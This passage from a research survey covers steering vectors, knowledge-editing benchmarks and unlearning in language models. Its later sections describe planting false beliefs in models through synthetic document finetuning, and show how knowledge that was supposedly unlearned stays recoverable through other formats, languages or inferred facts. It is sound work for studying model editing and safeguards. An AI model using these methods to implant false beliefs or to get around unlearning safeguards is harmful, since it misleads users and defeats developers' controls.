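As a model reads, each layer stores intermediate results for use in processing later tokens. A vector added so near the end of the network can change only what the last three layers store. Sun and Kazakov tested whether the answers to the eligibility questions depended on what the earlier layers store. They replaced the stored results of the first 61 layers, about 95% of the stored data, with those from a conversation that had stated B.

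The larger replacement raised correct eligibility judgments from 94 to 408 out of 512. Replacing only what the last three layers had stored left the number at 94. With the larger replacement, the score rose from 0 to 256 out of 256 on permission tasks, but only from 94 to 152 on time tasks.

The vector may therefore have failed on eligibility partly because the researchers added it after most of the information the model uses was already in place. This relates to the first theoretical requirement for carry-over, that the variant must run through the edited part. But the vector's placement does not explain why the model shifted toward old identifiers. In the earlier 16 worlds, Sun and Kazakov gave the model a history that stated B and then added the changes the vector had made in the last layers. On rearranged menus, correct choices fell from 28 to 23 out of 64, and choices of the old answer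 rose from 2 to 11.

A further experiment shows that a narrower edit can change the condition the model works from. The conversation listed the permissions of two profiles and only later named the one in force. Sun and Kazakov replaced the activations at one profile's list with those from a conversation where that list was different. At layer 15, 50 of 64 judgments changed as they should when the edited profile was in force, and only one of 64 went wrong when the other profile was in force. The same replacement at layers 31 and 47 changed none of these judgments.

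An edit to a condition should behave this way, because it matters only when the model has to use that condition. The evidence is limited because the main preregistered test, at layer 31, failed, while layer 15 was a planned secondary check. The patch also raised correct menu choices only from 8 to 18 out of 64. Part of that shortfall is the model's own limit, since it chose correctly only 33 times when the conversation really contained the changed list.

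### Pushes far larger than the model's own changes

In another case, a model computed from the new value after Shih and colleagues edited its record of a sequence of moves. Their success depended on how they had trained the model. Editing the record redirected the next step in a copy trained to write down the state after every move. In a copy trained on the same sequences to give only the final state, the edit did no better than chance, as in the original model. The same contrast appeared in Mistral-7B, where the next state followed the edit in 93% to 94% of cases after training on written steps and in 44% to 51% after training on final answers.

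A fix may therefore need a model that stores the relevant value where it can be edited. But in one version of the task, a probe could not read the next state from the second copy's activations at all, so that copy may not have been calculating the state.

Shih and colleagues then asked whether function vectors work by restoring the activation a model has when it does a task properly. They gave Qwen2.5-7B ten verbs with their past tenses, and Llama-3.1-8B ten English words with their Spanish translations. They also made a version of each prompt with the answers shuffled among the examples. The difference between the two versions' activations at the final token is the natural change that a vector would have to reproduce.

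The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The table shows how much each intervention on the shuffled prompt increased the right answer's lead over a wrong one, as a percentage of the effect of copying in the correct prompt's activations at every later layer.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
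| Function vector at working strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector shortened to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Another task's vector, at working length | 67% | −3% |
| Random vector, at working length | 18% | −32% |

In Qwen, a vector for the wrong task did at least as well as the right one, so testing only the right one would have made it seem much more specific than it was. In Llama, the direction clearly mattered. But the vector didn't work anywhere near the natural scale in either model.

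The copied activation may have failed because the model can also draw on the examples earlier in the prompt, which were still shuffled. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer per model, which they chose because steering worked well there. Their result therefore shows that a vector can succeed without recreating the model's normal activation, but it doesn't show that every successful vector works this way.

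Another test checked whether the vectors carried something like "give the correct answer". The models had to answer with one of two arbitrary labels, and the researchers swapped which label stood for the correct answer. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%. If a vector favoured the correct answer, its effect on the labels should have reversed when they were swapped. It did not, and part of the effect stayed with the same label. In this respect, the vectors resemble a push towards "February" more than a correction to the count of months.

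### Equal gains from different changes

An overall score can also hide which answers an intervention changed. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) studies a model's choice between calling a tool, asking for missing information, answering directly and declining. Its method applies a steering vector only when a classifier reading the model's activations detects a likely error of a particular kind.

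In Qwen3-8B, they compared steering with a simpler intervention that shifts the output scores of the possible actions. Steering corrected 40 decisions and broke none, a net gain of 40. The score shift corrected 41 and broke 2, a net gain of 39. Both interventions targeted 87 cases in which the model called a tool when it should have declined:

| Outcome for the 87 wrong tool calls | Steering | Score shift |
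|---|---|---|
| Model now declines, as it should | 38 | 37 |
| Model takes another wrong action | 14 | 21 |
| Model still calls the tool | 35 | 29 |

The decisions in the second row do not change accuracy, because they were wrong before and are still wrong. The difference between 14 and 21 could be due to chance (p = 0.189), and Li and Li do not conclude that steering is better. They argue that a researcher cannot tell from a net gain of about 40 what happened to the individual decisions.

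Steering can break many correct decisions even when it produces a net gain. In Phi-3.5-mini, it corrected 107 decisions and broke 52, for a net gain of 55. The classifier had triggered the vector on only 93 decisions that were already correct, so steering broke more than half of them. In Mistral-7B, the vector gained 12 decisions, which would have looked like a modest success without the control, in which random vectors gained 29 on average.

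Li and Li later set their criteria in advance and tested three models. Only Qwen3-8B met them all. Even in that model, the classifier triggered on just six correct decisions, so the absence of damage is only weak evidence that the vector is safe to apply to correct decisions.

### Would broader training help?

A vector trained on more varied questions should be less likely to rely on accidental features such as identifiers. Sun and Kazakov tested this idea on a small scale with two training sets, each containing eight menus per vector. The first, whose results appear in the table of choices and judgments, shuffled costs and eligibility together. The second changed only the costs in some menus and only the eligibility in others, so that training covered each influence separately.

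With the second set, correct choices rose from 33 to 114 out of 128 on familiar menus but fell from 35 to 33 on rearranged ones, and eligibility judgments stayed at 23. The model chose the old answer 20 times, up from 4, so it favored that answer less than it did with the first set, but it still did not use condition B.

In the earlier 16 worlds, the model chose correctly on 91 of 384 new menus with no vector, and on 200 when the text stated the condition. With vectors trained on one menu repeated eight times, it got 77 right. Variety in the training menus was better than repetition: varying only the identifiers and order gave 104 correct choices, and the two sets with varied facts gave 94 and 108.

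Eight menus are very few for a vector with 5,120 adjustable numbers. With hundreds of menus and new identifiers in each, memorising the answers would no longer work. Results from other areas give some reason for optimism. In *DiMaS* (2026), which steers models that control robots, learning from more tasks improved the steering, and the effect persisted on tasks left out of training. In *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), a vector trained on mathematics also raised coding scores in four models, by 1.5 to 3 percentage points.

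But those vectors' task may have been easier, because a general tendency, such as reasoning more carefully, could help with mathematics and code in much the same way. A changed permission, by contrast, has to be combined with the facts of each new menu, and it favours a different option each time. Training on more menus would also not help if the vector were still added after the layers that eligibility judgments depend on. Sun and Kazakov did not train vectors at earlier layers, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of narrow training from the effect of adding the vector late.

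Broader training also makes the result harder to test. If researchers added eligibility questions to the training set, the vector would probably make the model answer them correctly, but those answers would be no better as evidence than correct choices from a familiar menu. To show that the vector had changed the condition, the researchers would need another question that depends on the condition but was not used in training, such as which permission an ineligible option lacks.

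## Knowledge-editing benchmarks: does a changed fact reach its consequences

Sun and Kazakov needed questions that depended on a changed condition but were not used in training. Such questions are easier to write when the change is to a stored fact, because a public database can supply the consequences. Researchers have therefore tested knowledge edits on thousands of task variants.

Take an edit that Qin and colleagues use as an example, which makes a model answer that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria. A researcher could test it with questions like these:

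| Test | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited sentence | "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" | Syria |
| Paraphrase | "What is Leonardo DiCaprio's nationality?" | Syrian |
| Alias | "Leonardo Wilhelm DiCaprio is a citizen of" | Syria |
| Reversed question | "Which star of *Titanic* is a Syrian citizen?" | Leonardo DiCaprio |
| Two steps | "What is the currency of the country Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of?" | Syrian pound |
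| Negation | "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" | any country except Syria |
| Another language | "De quel pays Leonardo DiCaprio est-il citoyen ?" | la Syrie |
| Unrelated fact | "Leonardo DiCaprio was born in the city of" | Los Angeles |

The older benchmarks, zsRE and CounterFact, mainly tested the edited sentence, paraphrases of it, and facts that should stay the same. Two benchmarks from 2023 also tested facts that should change as a consequence of the edit.

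### Six tests in RippleEdits

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses "ripple effects" to mean the other answers that should change when a fact changes. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, draws on Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. It contains 2,000 recently added facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. For the random and popular facts, the researchers replaced the object with a false one of the same type, such as London instead of Paris as the capital of France. They then used hand-written rules and templates to produce roughly 19 to 27 test questions per edit.

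The questions fall into six categories. The table illustrates four of them with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and lists average scores for three editing methods on GPT-2 XL. MEND trains a small network to turn gradients into weight changes, and MEMIT extends ROME to many facts and several layers.

| Category | What the model should answer | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
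|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Compositionality I | Prince's sibling has Carminowe's profession | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Compositionality II | The founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) has Carminowe as a sibling | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

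The fifth category asks about the subject under another name, and models scored at least 86.8% on it in every setting. The last checks that the model still names Prince's other siblings after the edit.

These scores include only edits that worked on the original sentence, and only questions for which the model already knew the necessary facts. The low scores on relation specificity are therefore a sign of damage. After a ROME edit, the model correctly answered fewer than four in ten questions about facts it had known and should have kept.

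Even when an edit failed to produce the correct answer to a related question, it usually changed the model's response. Cohen and colleagues read 200 wrong answers from LLaMA after ROME edits. The model gave the original answer in 20.5% of them, avoided answering in 45%, and produced a wrong name or unrelated text in the remaining 34.5%.

The consequences of an edit were also harder to change for well-known subjects. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for random facts and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because popular subjects have more related facts that must change.

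### Chains of facts in MQuAKE

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested longer chains of facts in *MQuAKE*. One question asks which city is home to the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator. The original answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and his employer, Pixar, is based there. The researchers edited two facts, making James Watt the creator of WALL-E and moving the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The database lists the University of Glasgow as Watt's employer, so the answer should now be Beijing.

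The benchmark used only chains in which GPT-J could recall every original fact separately. Each chain had two to four steps and three versions of its question, and a right answer to any version counted as a success.

| GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | All facts in the chain recalled | Chain question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing (original answers) | – | 100% | 40.5% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% |
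| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% |

After a MEMIT edit, the model usually had all the facts it needed to answer a chain question but could rarely combine them. The edit only partly explains this. Even the unedited model answered only 40.5% of the chain questions correctly, so that is a fairer target than 100%.

Asking the model to write out its reasoning raised ROME's score to 19.9%. If the model writes "the creator of WALL-E is James Watt", it can read the name from its own text instead of carrying it from one internal step to the next.

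A second part of MQuAKE uses real changes, such as Rishi Sunak replacing Boris Johnson as British prime minister. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT recalled the new facts every time but answered only 0.3% of the chain questions. When it wrote out its reasoning, a model edited with MEND answered 38.2%, not far below the unedited model's 46.8%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that MEND is especially good at editing certain relations, such as heads of state.

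### Putting the new fact in the prompt

Both groups got better results without changing any weights. Cohen and colleagues began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On RippleEdits, this beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points in GPT-NeoX and by 29 in LLaMA.

Zhong and colleagues' method, MeLLo, stores the edited facts in a separate list. The model splits a question into smaller ones, answers each and checks the answer against the most relevant fact on the list. With one chain edited at a time, GPT-J scored 38.9% using MeLLo, compared with 11.8% using MEMIT with written reasoning. MeLLo's score fell to 14.2% when the list held the edits for 3,000 chains.

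The advantage probably arises because attention can retrieve a fact from the prompt wherever the model needs it, whereas a ROME edit acts at a single layer.

The advantage depends on the model. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *RIPPLECOT* that on RippleEdits, "Imagine that" prompts scored 26.1% in GPT-J, while MEMIT scored 50.2%. In Vicuna-7B, the prompts scored 82.0% and MEMIT scored 59.3%. The method depends on the model's ability to reason from a statement that contradicts what it learned. Zhao and colleagues added worked examples, each with a new fact, a question and the reasoning that connects them. This raised Vicuna's MQuAKE score from 20.6% to 87.3%, but the examples came from MQuAKE itself, so they closely resembled the test questions.

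*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (August 2026) compared methods on the same RippleEdits subjects. Retrieval, which looks up the relevant fact and adds it to the prompt, still did best. In Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 43.8%. AlphaEdit, a newer relative of ROME that tries to protect other knowledge, scored 16.8%. ROME scored 14.5%, and WISE, which keeps edits in a separate memory, scored 14.2%.

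Using the same subjects matters because RippleEdits normally drops edits that fail on the original sentence. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) started with 100 edits per condition, and between 18 and 99 passed this check, depending on the condition. A method that succeeds only on easy edits may get a misleadingly high score for their consequences.

### Letting the model finish its answer

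Tests of the edited sentence can be misleading too. Many use teacher forcing, in which the model is given the correct answer so far and only has to predict the next token. If it gets the first token wrong, it is still given the correct one before it predicts the second. These tests also cut the model's answer off at the length of the correct one.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, edited Llama-2-7b-chat on ordinary quiz questions it had got wrong. They then let the edited models write their own answers and had another language model judge them. The six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% on the usual tests.

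How answers were cut off made the largest difference. After ROME edits to Llama-3-8b, 95.4% of answers were right when the researchers stopped them at the correct length, but only 47.8% were right when the model decided where to stop. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, some models kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Others contradicted themselves, writing for example "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". A reader could still use the Röntgen answer, so part of the drop reflects damage to the models' writing rather than a failure to change the fact.

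When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another, later edits overwrote earlier ones and the results were much worse. ROME and MEMIT succeeded on at most 0.2% of the edited questions. Retraining a single layer on the new answers succeeded on 40.5% on average across three models, but it also destroyed most of the unrelated knowledge tested.

### What gradient similarity predicts

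Qin and colleagues tried to predict which consequences an edit would reach. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradient for the original fact and the gradient for each related fact. They then compared these similarities with the results of ROME and MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, mainly on RippleEdits questions about popular subjects.

The highest correlation was 0.85, but the results formed two clusters, one of successes and one of failures, so the correlation may mostly reflect the gap between them. Gradient similarity would then be less useful for predicting small differences within either cluster. It also did not predict how much an edit changed facts that should stay the same.

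Three kinds of failure show what the measure captures:

- **Negation.** After the DiCaprio edit, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients of the plain and negated sentences were very similar, and edits that made "Syria" more likely in one did so almost equally in the other.
- **Related questions.** When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria". The gradient for this answer was much closer to the edit's gradient than the one for "Arabic" was.
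- **Another language.** In Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, gradients for the same fact in the two languages had a similarity near zero, and edits in one language rarely worked in the other.

Qin and colleagues link all three failures to low similarity in their summary, but their negation results show high similarity. High similarity means that an edit will probably make the same answer more likely on the other question, whether or not that answer is correct there.

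### Adding the consequences by hand

If an edit does not change the facts that follow from it, researchers can edit those facts too. Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) did this in *K-Edit*, using facts from Wikidata. After editing a model to name Rishi Sunak as prime minister, they also edited it to complete "The spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister is" with "Akshata Murty", using MEMIT for both edits.

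To test whether this did more than teach the model the test answers, they repeated the experiment without the links that the MQuAKE questions required. For example, if a question asked about the prime minister's spouse, the extra edits could still cover where he was born but not whom he married.

| MQuAKE accuracy | GPT-J | Falcon-7b |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 8.1% | 5.9% |
| K-Edit without the tested links | 11.5% | 8.2% |
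| K-Edit | 14.5% | 11.1% |
| Unedited model (original answers) | 43.4% | 38.1% |

About half of the gain remained when the researchers left out the tested links, possibly because the extra edits all target a phrase such as "United Kingdom Prime Minister". The model may have learned to process this phrase as a reference to Sunak, which would help with any question about him. But this carry-over is between closely related questions, and the scores are still far below those of the unedited model.

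The other half looks like memorisation. When GPT-J wrote out its reasoning, its score on two-step questions rose by 7.9 points, but 6.0 of those points depended on including the tested link. On three- and four-step questions the gain was smaller, and nearly all of it remained when the link was left out.

*ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses logical rules to choose the extra edits. Suppose a researcher changes Alice's father to Carol. One rule is that a person's mother is their father's spouse, so the method queries the model for Carol's spouse. If the model answers "Mary", the method also changes Alice's mother to Mary. The researchers found candidate rules by looking for frequent patterns in Wikidata, then kept only those the language model classified as generally valid.

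In Llama-3-8B, this method raised MEMIT's score on logical generalisation from 18.6% to 58.7%, but that category tests the same kind of consequence that the method writes into the model. Scores on RippleEdits' two-step questions, which the rules cover less directly, rose only from 34.3% to 37.4%. With three other editing methods, logical generalisation rose by 42 to 46 points and two-step questions by 6 to 14. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from storing more facts, not from a better ability to work out consequences.

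Dong and colleagues also checked whether models failed because they did not know the linking facts. They kept only questions whose linking facts the model already knew, and a variant of MEMIT still scored 19.5% on logical generalisation without the extra edits. When they put the linking facts in the prompt for the full set of questions, the logical generalisation score rose to 33.1%, and the score on two-step questions rose from about 33% to 68%. The model could often combine an edited fact with a linking fact in the prompt, but not with one stored in its weights.

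### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

An obvious way to improve an edit would be to make it in the part of the model that stores the fact. ROME's designers used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. This method adds noise to the subject's name until the model loses the answer, then restores the original activations one location at a time to see which ones bring the answer back.

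*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing shows where to edit, using 652 facts in GPT-J. If it does, edits should work best at the layers where restoring activations has the largest effect. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between that effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

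These percentages overstate the contrast, because edits scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But the finding also held for other measures, including success on paraphrases, and for three other editing methods. Even when Hase and colleagues changed the task to erasing or strengthening a known fact, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

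Their explanation is that a strong enough edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, without changing the place where the model stores the fact. The silent paths that Makelov and colleagues described are one way this could happen.

Hase and colleagues did not test two-step questions. For these, He and colleagues found that the best layer to edit depends on whether the edited fact comes first or second. Their finding supports choosing a layer by where the model will use the fact, but it does not show that causal tracing can find that layer.

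### Consequences the benchmarks leave out

RippleEdits and MQuAKE are good at detecting edits that change little beyond one sentence. They contain thousands of questions with definite answers, and RippleEdits also tests whether closely related facts that should stay the same do so. It does not test more distant facts, such as whether editing the capital of France changes the model's answer about the population of Poland.

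Each fact in the two benchmarks links a subject to an object through a single relation, and the questions come from templates or, in MQuAKE, from another language model. Neither benchmark tests a procedure such as counting months past December, where a correct repair would have to produce a different answer for each new question.

Some consequences are also debatable. A Syrian citizen may well speak English, so a model that keeps English as DiCaprio's language has not necessarily failed. Dong and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes two people siblings, which leaves unclear whose father becomes the father of both. They also point out that a linking fact in the model may differ from the one in Wikidata. If the model places a university in a different city than Wikidata does, it can reason correctly from an edit and still get the benchmark's question wrong.

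Finally, the benchmarks provide little evidence about consequences that the model could not have worked out before the edit. RippleEdits excludes questions if the model lacks the facts they require. MQuAKE includes many chains that GPT-J could not follow even with the original facts. For those, a wrong answer after the edit does not show that the edit failed to carry over. It would be fairer to report results separately for chains that the unedited model could follow.

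### Facts taught through thousands of documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested consequences further from the original fact. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B treat 24 false claims as true, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, or estimate what a bakery spends on equipment maintenance.

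The researchers compared AlphaEdit and a persuasive prompt with synthetic document finetuning. For synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts that assume the claim is true. The researchers then train the model being edited on these texts, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

AlphaEdit did poorly on all three kinds of task, even though the researchers made a separate edit for each part of a detailed description of the claim. Prompting and training on documents both made the model use the claim in most cases. But the prompted model often gave the claim up when it was told to answer from first principles or faced objections over several turns, while the model trained on documents usually defended it.

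Slocum and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers. Having it think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens did not consistently make it less likely to accept the false claims.

The training was less successful with claims that contradict basic knowledge. After training on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used that law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

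It is unclear how much of the success is generalisation, because the documents came from descriptions that already included some implications of each claim. The model may therefore have read about consequences close to those in the tests. This problem also arises with K-Edit, but here it is on a much larger scale. The method is also much closer to broad retraining than to editing one fact. But Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents worked better than paraphrases of a single description, so repetition alone does not explain the result.

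Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, placing each fact in a marked part of the prompt before its document. They then tested the model by putting facts that were not in the training data in the same part of the prompt. They counted an answer as a success if the model used the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

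So the model had learned a general way of using any fact it received. On questions about causes and rough estimates, it often came close to models trained on documents about that one fact, but it changed its answer more easily when a user disagreed. It also kept more of its other knowledge. Models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, even though their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

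## Experiments on removing harmful knowledge and behaviour

A knowledge edit replaces one answer with another, while unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge or a particular behaviour from a trained model. Developers use unlearning when they want a model to have no answer, for example to a question about building a weapon or about where a private person lives.

Removal is harder to demonstrate than repair because it has to close every route through the model to the unwanted answer, while a repair needs only one working route to the right answer. A model might give Stephen King's year of birth in reply to a direct question, pick it from a list, state it in Turkish, or work it out from his age when a certain book came out. If a method had an independent 90% chance of closing each of five such routes, it would close all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

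A model's failure to answer is also weaker evidence about what it knows than a correct answer is. The model may have lost the knowledge, or it may only have learned to refuse questions of that kind.

Most unlearning methods briefly retrain the model. Gradient ascent reverses training, changing the weights to make the unwanted text less likely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) does this more cautiously, by comparing the model with its original version. Refusal training teaches the model to reply "I don't know".

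### The same fact in four formats

In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tried to make models forget 200 well-known people, then asked about them in four formats. One format has the model spell out its answer character by character, which requires different tokens from those in the training text. The table gives the probability of the right answer in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

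| | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 46.1% | 77.5% | 71.5% | 42.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.5% | 39.5% | 57.2% | 36.3% |
| NPO | 24.5% | 36.1% | 57.5% | 35.1% |
| Refusal training | 19.3% | 51.1% | 67.4% | 34.3% |
| Concept redirection | 13.1% | 31.3% | 54.0% | 30.3% |

Refusal training on direct questions cut the probability of right answers about the targets by 58% in that format, but by only 6% in multiple choice. The 58% is misleading, because the same training cut the probability by 48% for other people, whom the model was supposed to remember. The model had mostly learned to refuse direct questions. In multiple choice, the probability fell about as much for the other people (5%) as for the targets.

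Gradient ascent and NPO used ordinary text about each person, and their effects carried over well between direct questions and fill-in-the-blank questions. They did worse on multiple-choice questions, where the answer was a letter such as "A" instead of "1947". Ye and colleagues conclude that these methods suppress particular tokens and leave much of the knowledge in place. Part of the gap arises because a model that knew nothing would still pick the right one of four options a quarter of the time. According to *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), a test's result can also depend on whether researchers compare the probabilities of the letters or of the answers' full text.

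Ye and colleagues' own method, concept redirection, makes a small weight edit similar to ROME that leads the model to process "Stephen King" as if it were another name, such as "Donald Trump". In Llama, it beat the other methods in every format and reduced correct answers about other people by at most 8%. All four formats name the person, so they can all trigger the edit. A question that leads to King without naming him would be a harder test, because the edit changes what the model recalls when it reads the name and probably leaves the facts stored.

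### From one language to another

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on facts about 200 invented authors, using one language per copy. They then trained each copy, again in a single language, to say it did not know the answers to questions about two of those authors. The table shows how far scores on these questions fell when they were asked in the language in which the copy had learned the facts.

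| Facts learned and tested in | Score before | Unlearning in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning removed almost all of the knowledge when it was done in the language of the facts, but usually left most of it accessible when done in another language. The effect also differed by direction. Unlearning in English lowered the score on the Turkish facts by 55 points, while unlearning in Turkish lowered the score on the English facts by only 16. Xiang and colleagues suggest that unlearning carries over more strongly from languages with a large share of the model's original training data, such as English and Chinese.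 The English results fit this, but unlearning in Chinese had the weakest or second-weakest effect on each of the other four languages. Unlearning also seems to carry over better between languages that share a script or language family.

A further experiment suggests why the effect often stays in one language. Before unlearning, the model that had learned the facts in English scored poorly on German questions, but it gained 61 points when told to answer them in English. So it could find the fact from a German question but failed to express it in German. Unlearning barely changed how similar the model's activations were across languages in the early and middle layers, and mainly altered the later ones. Unlearning therefore seems to interfere more with producing the answer than with finding it. However, similar activations do not prove that the model still retrieves the fact, and the large loss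 on Turkish facts shows that unlearning in English changed something that English and Turkish share.

Other studies broadly agree. In *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026), unlearning mostly affected the language it was performed in, with partial transfer between similar languages such as English and French. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports uneven and asymmetric transfer in three further models. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a more hopeful result, that unlearning in several languages at once also improved unlearning in languages left out of the procedure.

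### Facts that imply the removed fact

Even if a model no longer states a fact in any format or language, it may know other facts from which that fact can be inferred. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* with 200 facts that each of two models knew. After unlearning, they looked for related facts that the model still affirmed and gave these to another language model, which rated from 0 to 5 how confidently it could infer the unlearned fact.

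In one case, the fact targeted for removal was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model became uncertain about this, but it still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. Together, these two claims make the removed fact a good guess, though not a certainty.

Wei and colleagues tested 40 combinations of model, method and training format. In most of them, taking related facts into account lowered the measured success of unlearning by at least 20%. Many of these drops started from scores that were already close to zero, such as a fall from 0.027 to 0.007 on a scale where 1 is complete success. In the 12 combinations that scored above 0.5 on the target fact alone, the drop was between 2% and 31%. But 10 of those 12 also changed more than a fifth of the model's answers about neighbouring facts, so they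 made the target fact harder to recover indirectly partly by damaging the model's knowledge of those neighbouring facts.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to stop models from inferring a removed fact from related facts. In the Harry Potter novels, Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. A model that forgets this can still infer it if it knows that Arthur is the father of both, or that Molly is the mother of both. Removing all four facts about the parents prevents both inferences, but removing one fact about Arthur and one about Molly is enough.

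Among the sets of facts it could remove, the method chooses the one in which the model has the least total confidence, which mathematicians call a minimum cut. This assumes that losing those facts does the least harm. Suppose the model's confidence that Arthur is the father is 0.9 for Ron and 0.7 for Ginny, and its confidence that Molly is the mother is 0.8 for Ron and 0.6 for Ginny. The method removes the two facts about Ginny, whose confidence values add up to 1.3.

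The results below are for a version of NPO that also trains on facts the model should keep. A route scores 1 if the model now gets any of its facts wrong, and otherwise scores the proportion of confidence lost in its weakest fact.

| Facts removed | Qwen3.5-27B: routes weakened | Neighbouring answers unchanged | Gemma4-31B: routes weakened | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
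| Target and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

The minimum cut is a good compromise in Qwen and a weaker one in Gemma. Unlearning the target alone already weakened many routes, which means it damaged other knowledge, but the score wrongly counts this as success. The method can close only the routes it finds. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of targets in Qwen from 50 to 200, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.73, possibly because the search missed more routes for the additional targets.

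### Editing the lookup or the readout

Researchers can try to change a step that all the routes share, instead of closing the routes one at a time. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, using facts about which sport an athlete plays. Earlier research had divided recall of such facts into two stages. In the lookup stage, MLP layers add information about the sport while the model processes the athlete's name. In the readout stage, later components turn this information into an answer. Guo and colleagues argue that methods such as causal tracing, which search for components that affect the output, tend to pick out the readout stage.

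To find the lookup stage, the researchers trained probes to read each athlete's sport from each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They retrained only these layers to give 16 or 64 athletes a different sport, always using the same sentence format. For comparison, they made the same edits in components chosen by other methods. On multiple-choice questions, averaged over three models, the rate of new answers was over 40 percentage points higher after the lookup edits than after any other edit. After edits based on causal tracing, a probe could still read the original sport from early layers almost perfectly.

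But the choice of components made little difference when the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player to golf, and did the same for two other sports. Editing the readout may be enough in that case, because it can turn one sport into another regardless of the athlete. Most of the experiments also replaced a fact instead of removing it, so they are better evidence about where to edit than about whether the old knowledge is gone.

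Later studies disagree about how much it helps to know where a model stores a fact. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) trained personal details of invented people into models with 1 and 7 billion weights. For each group of people, training could change only a chosen 5% of the weights eligible to store the details. Existing unlearning methods performed well when judged by the models' answers, but mostly missed the weights that held the details. A simple gradient method given the true location removed the details more thoroughly than the best existing methods.

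Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, also planted facts in known places and could identify those places almost perfectly. But removing a fact from where it was stored gave the better result for only 17 of 36 facts, no better than chance. Changing the model through LoRA gave the better result for 35 of the 36. They scored each removal by subtracting the damage to other knowledge from the amount forgotten, so the best place to intervene depends on side effects as well as storage.

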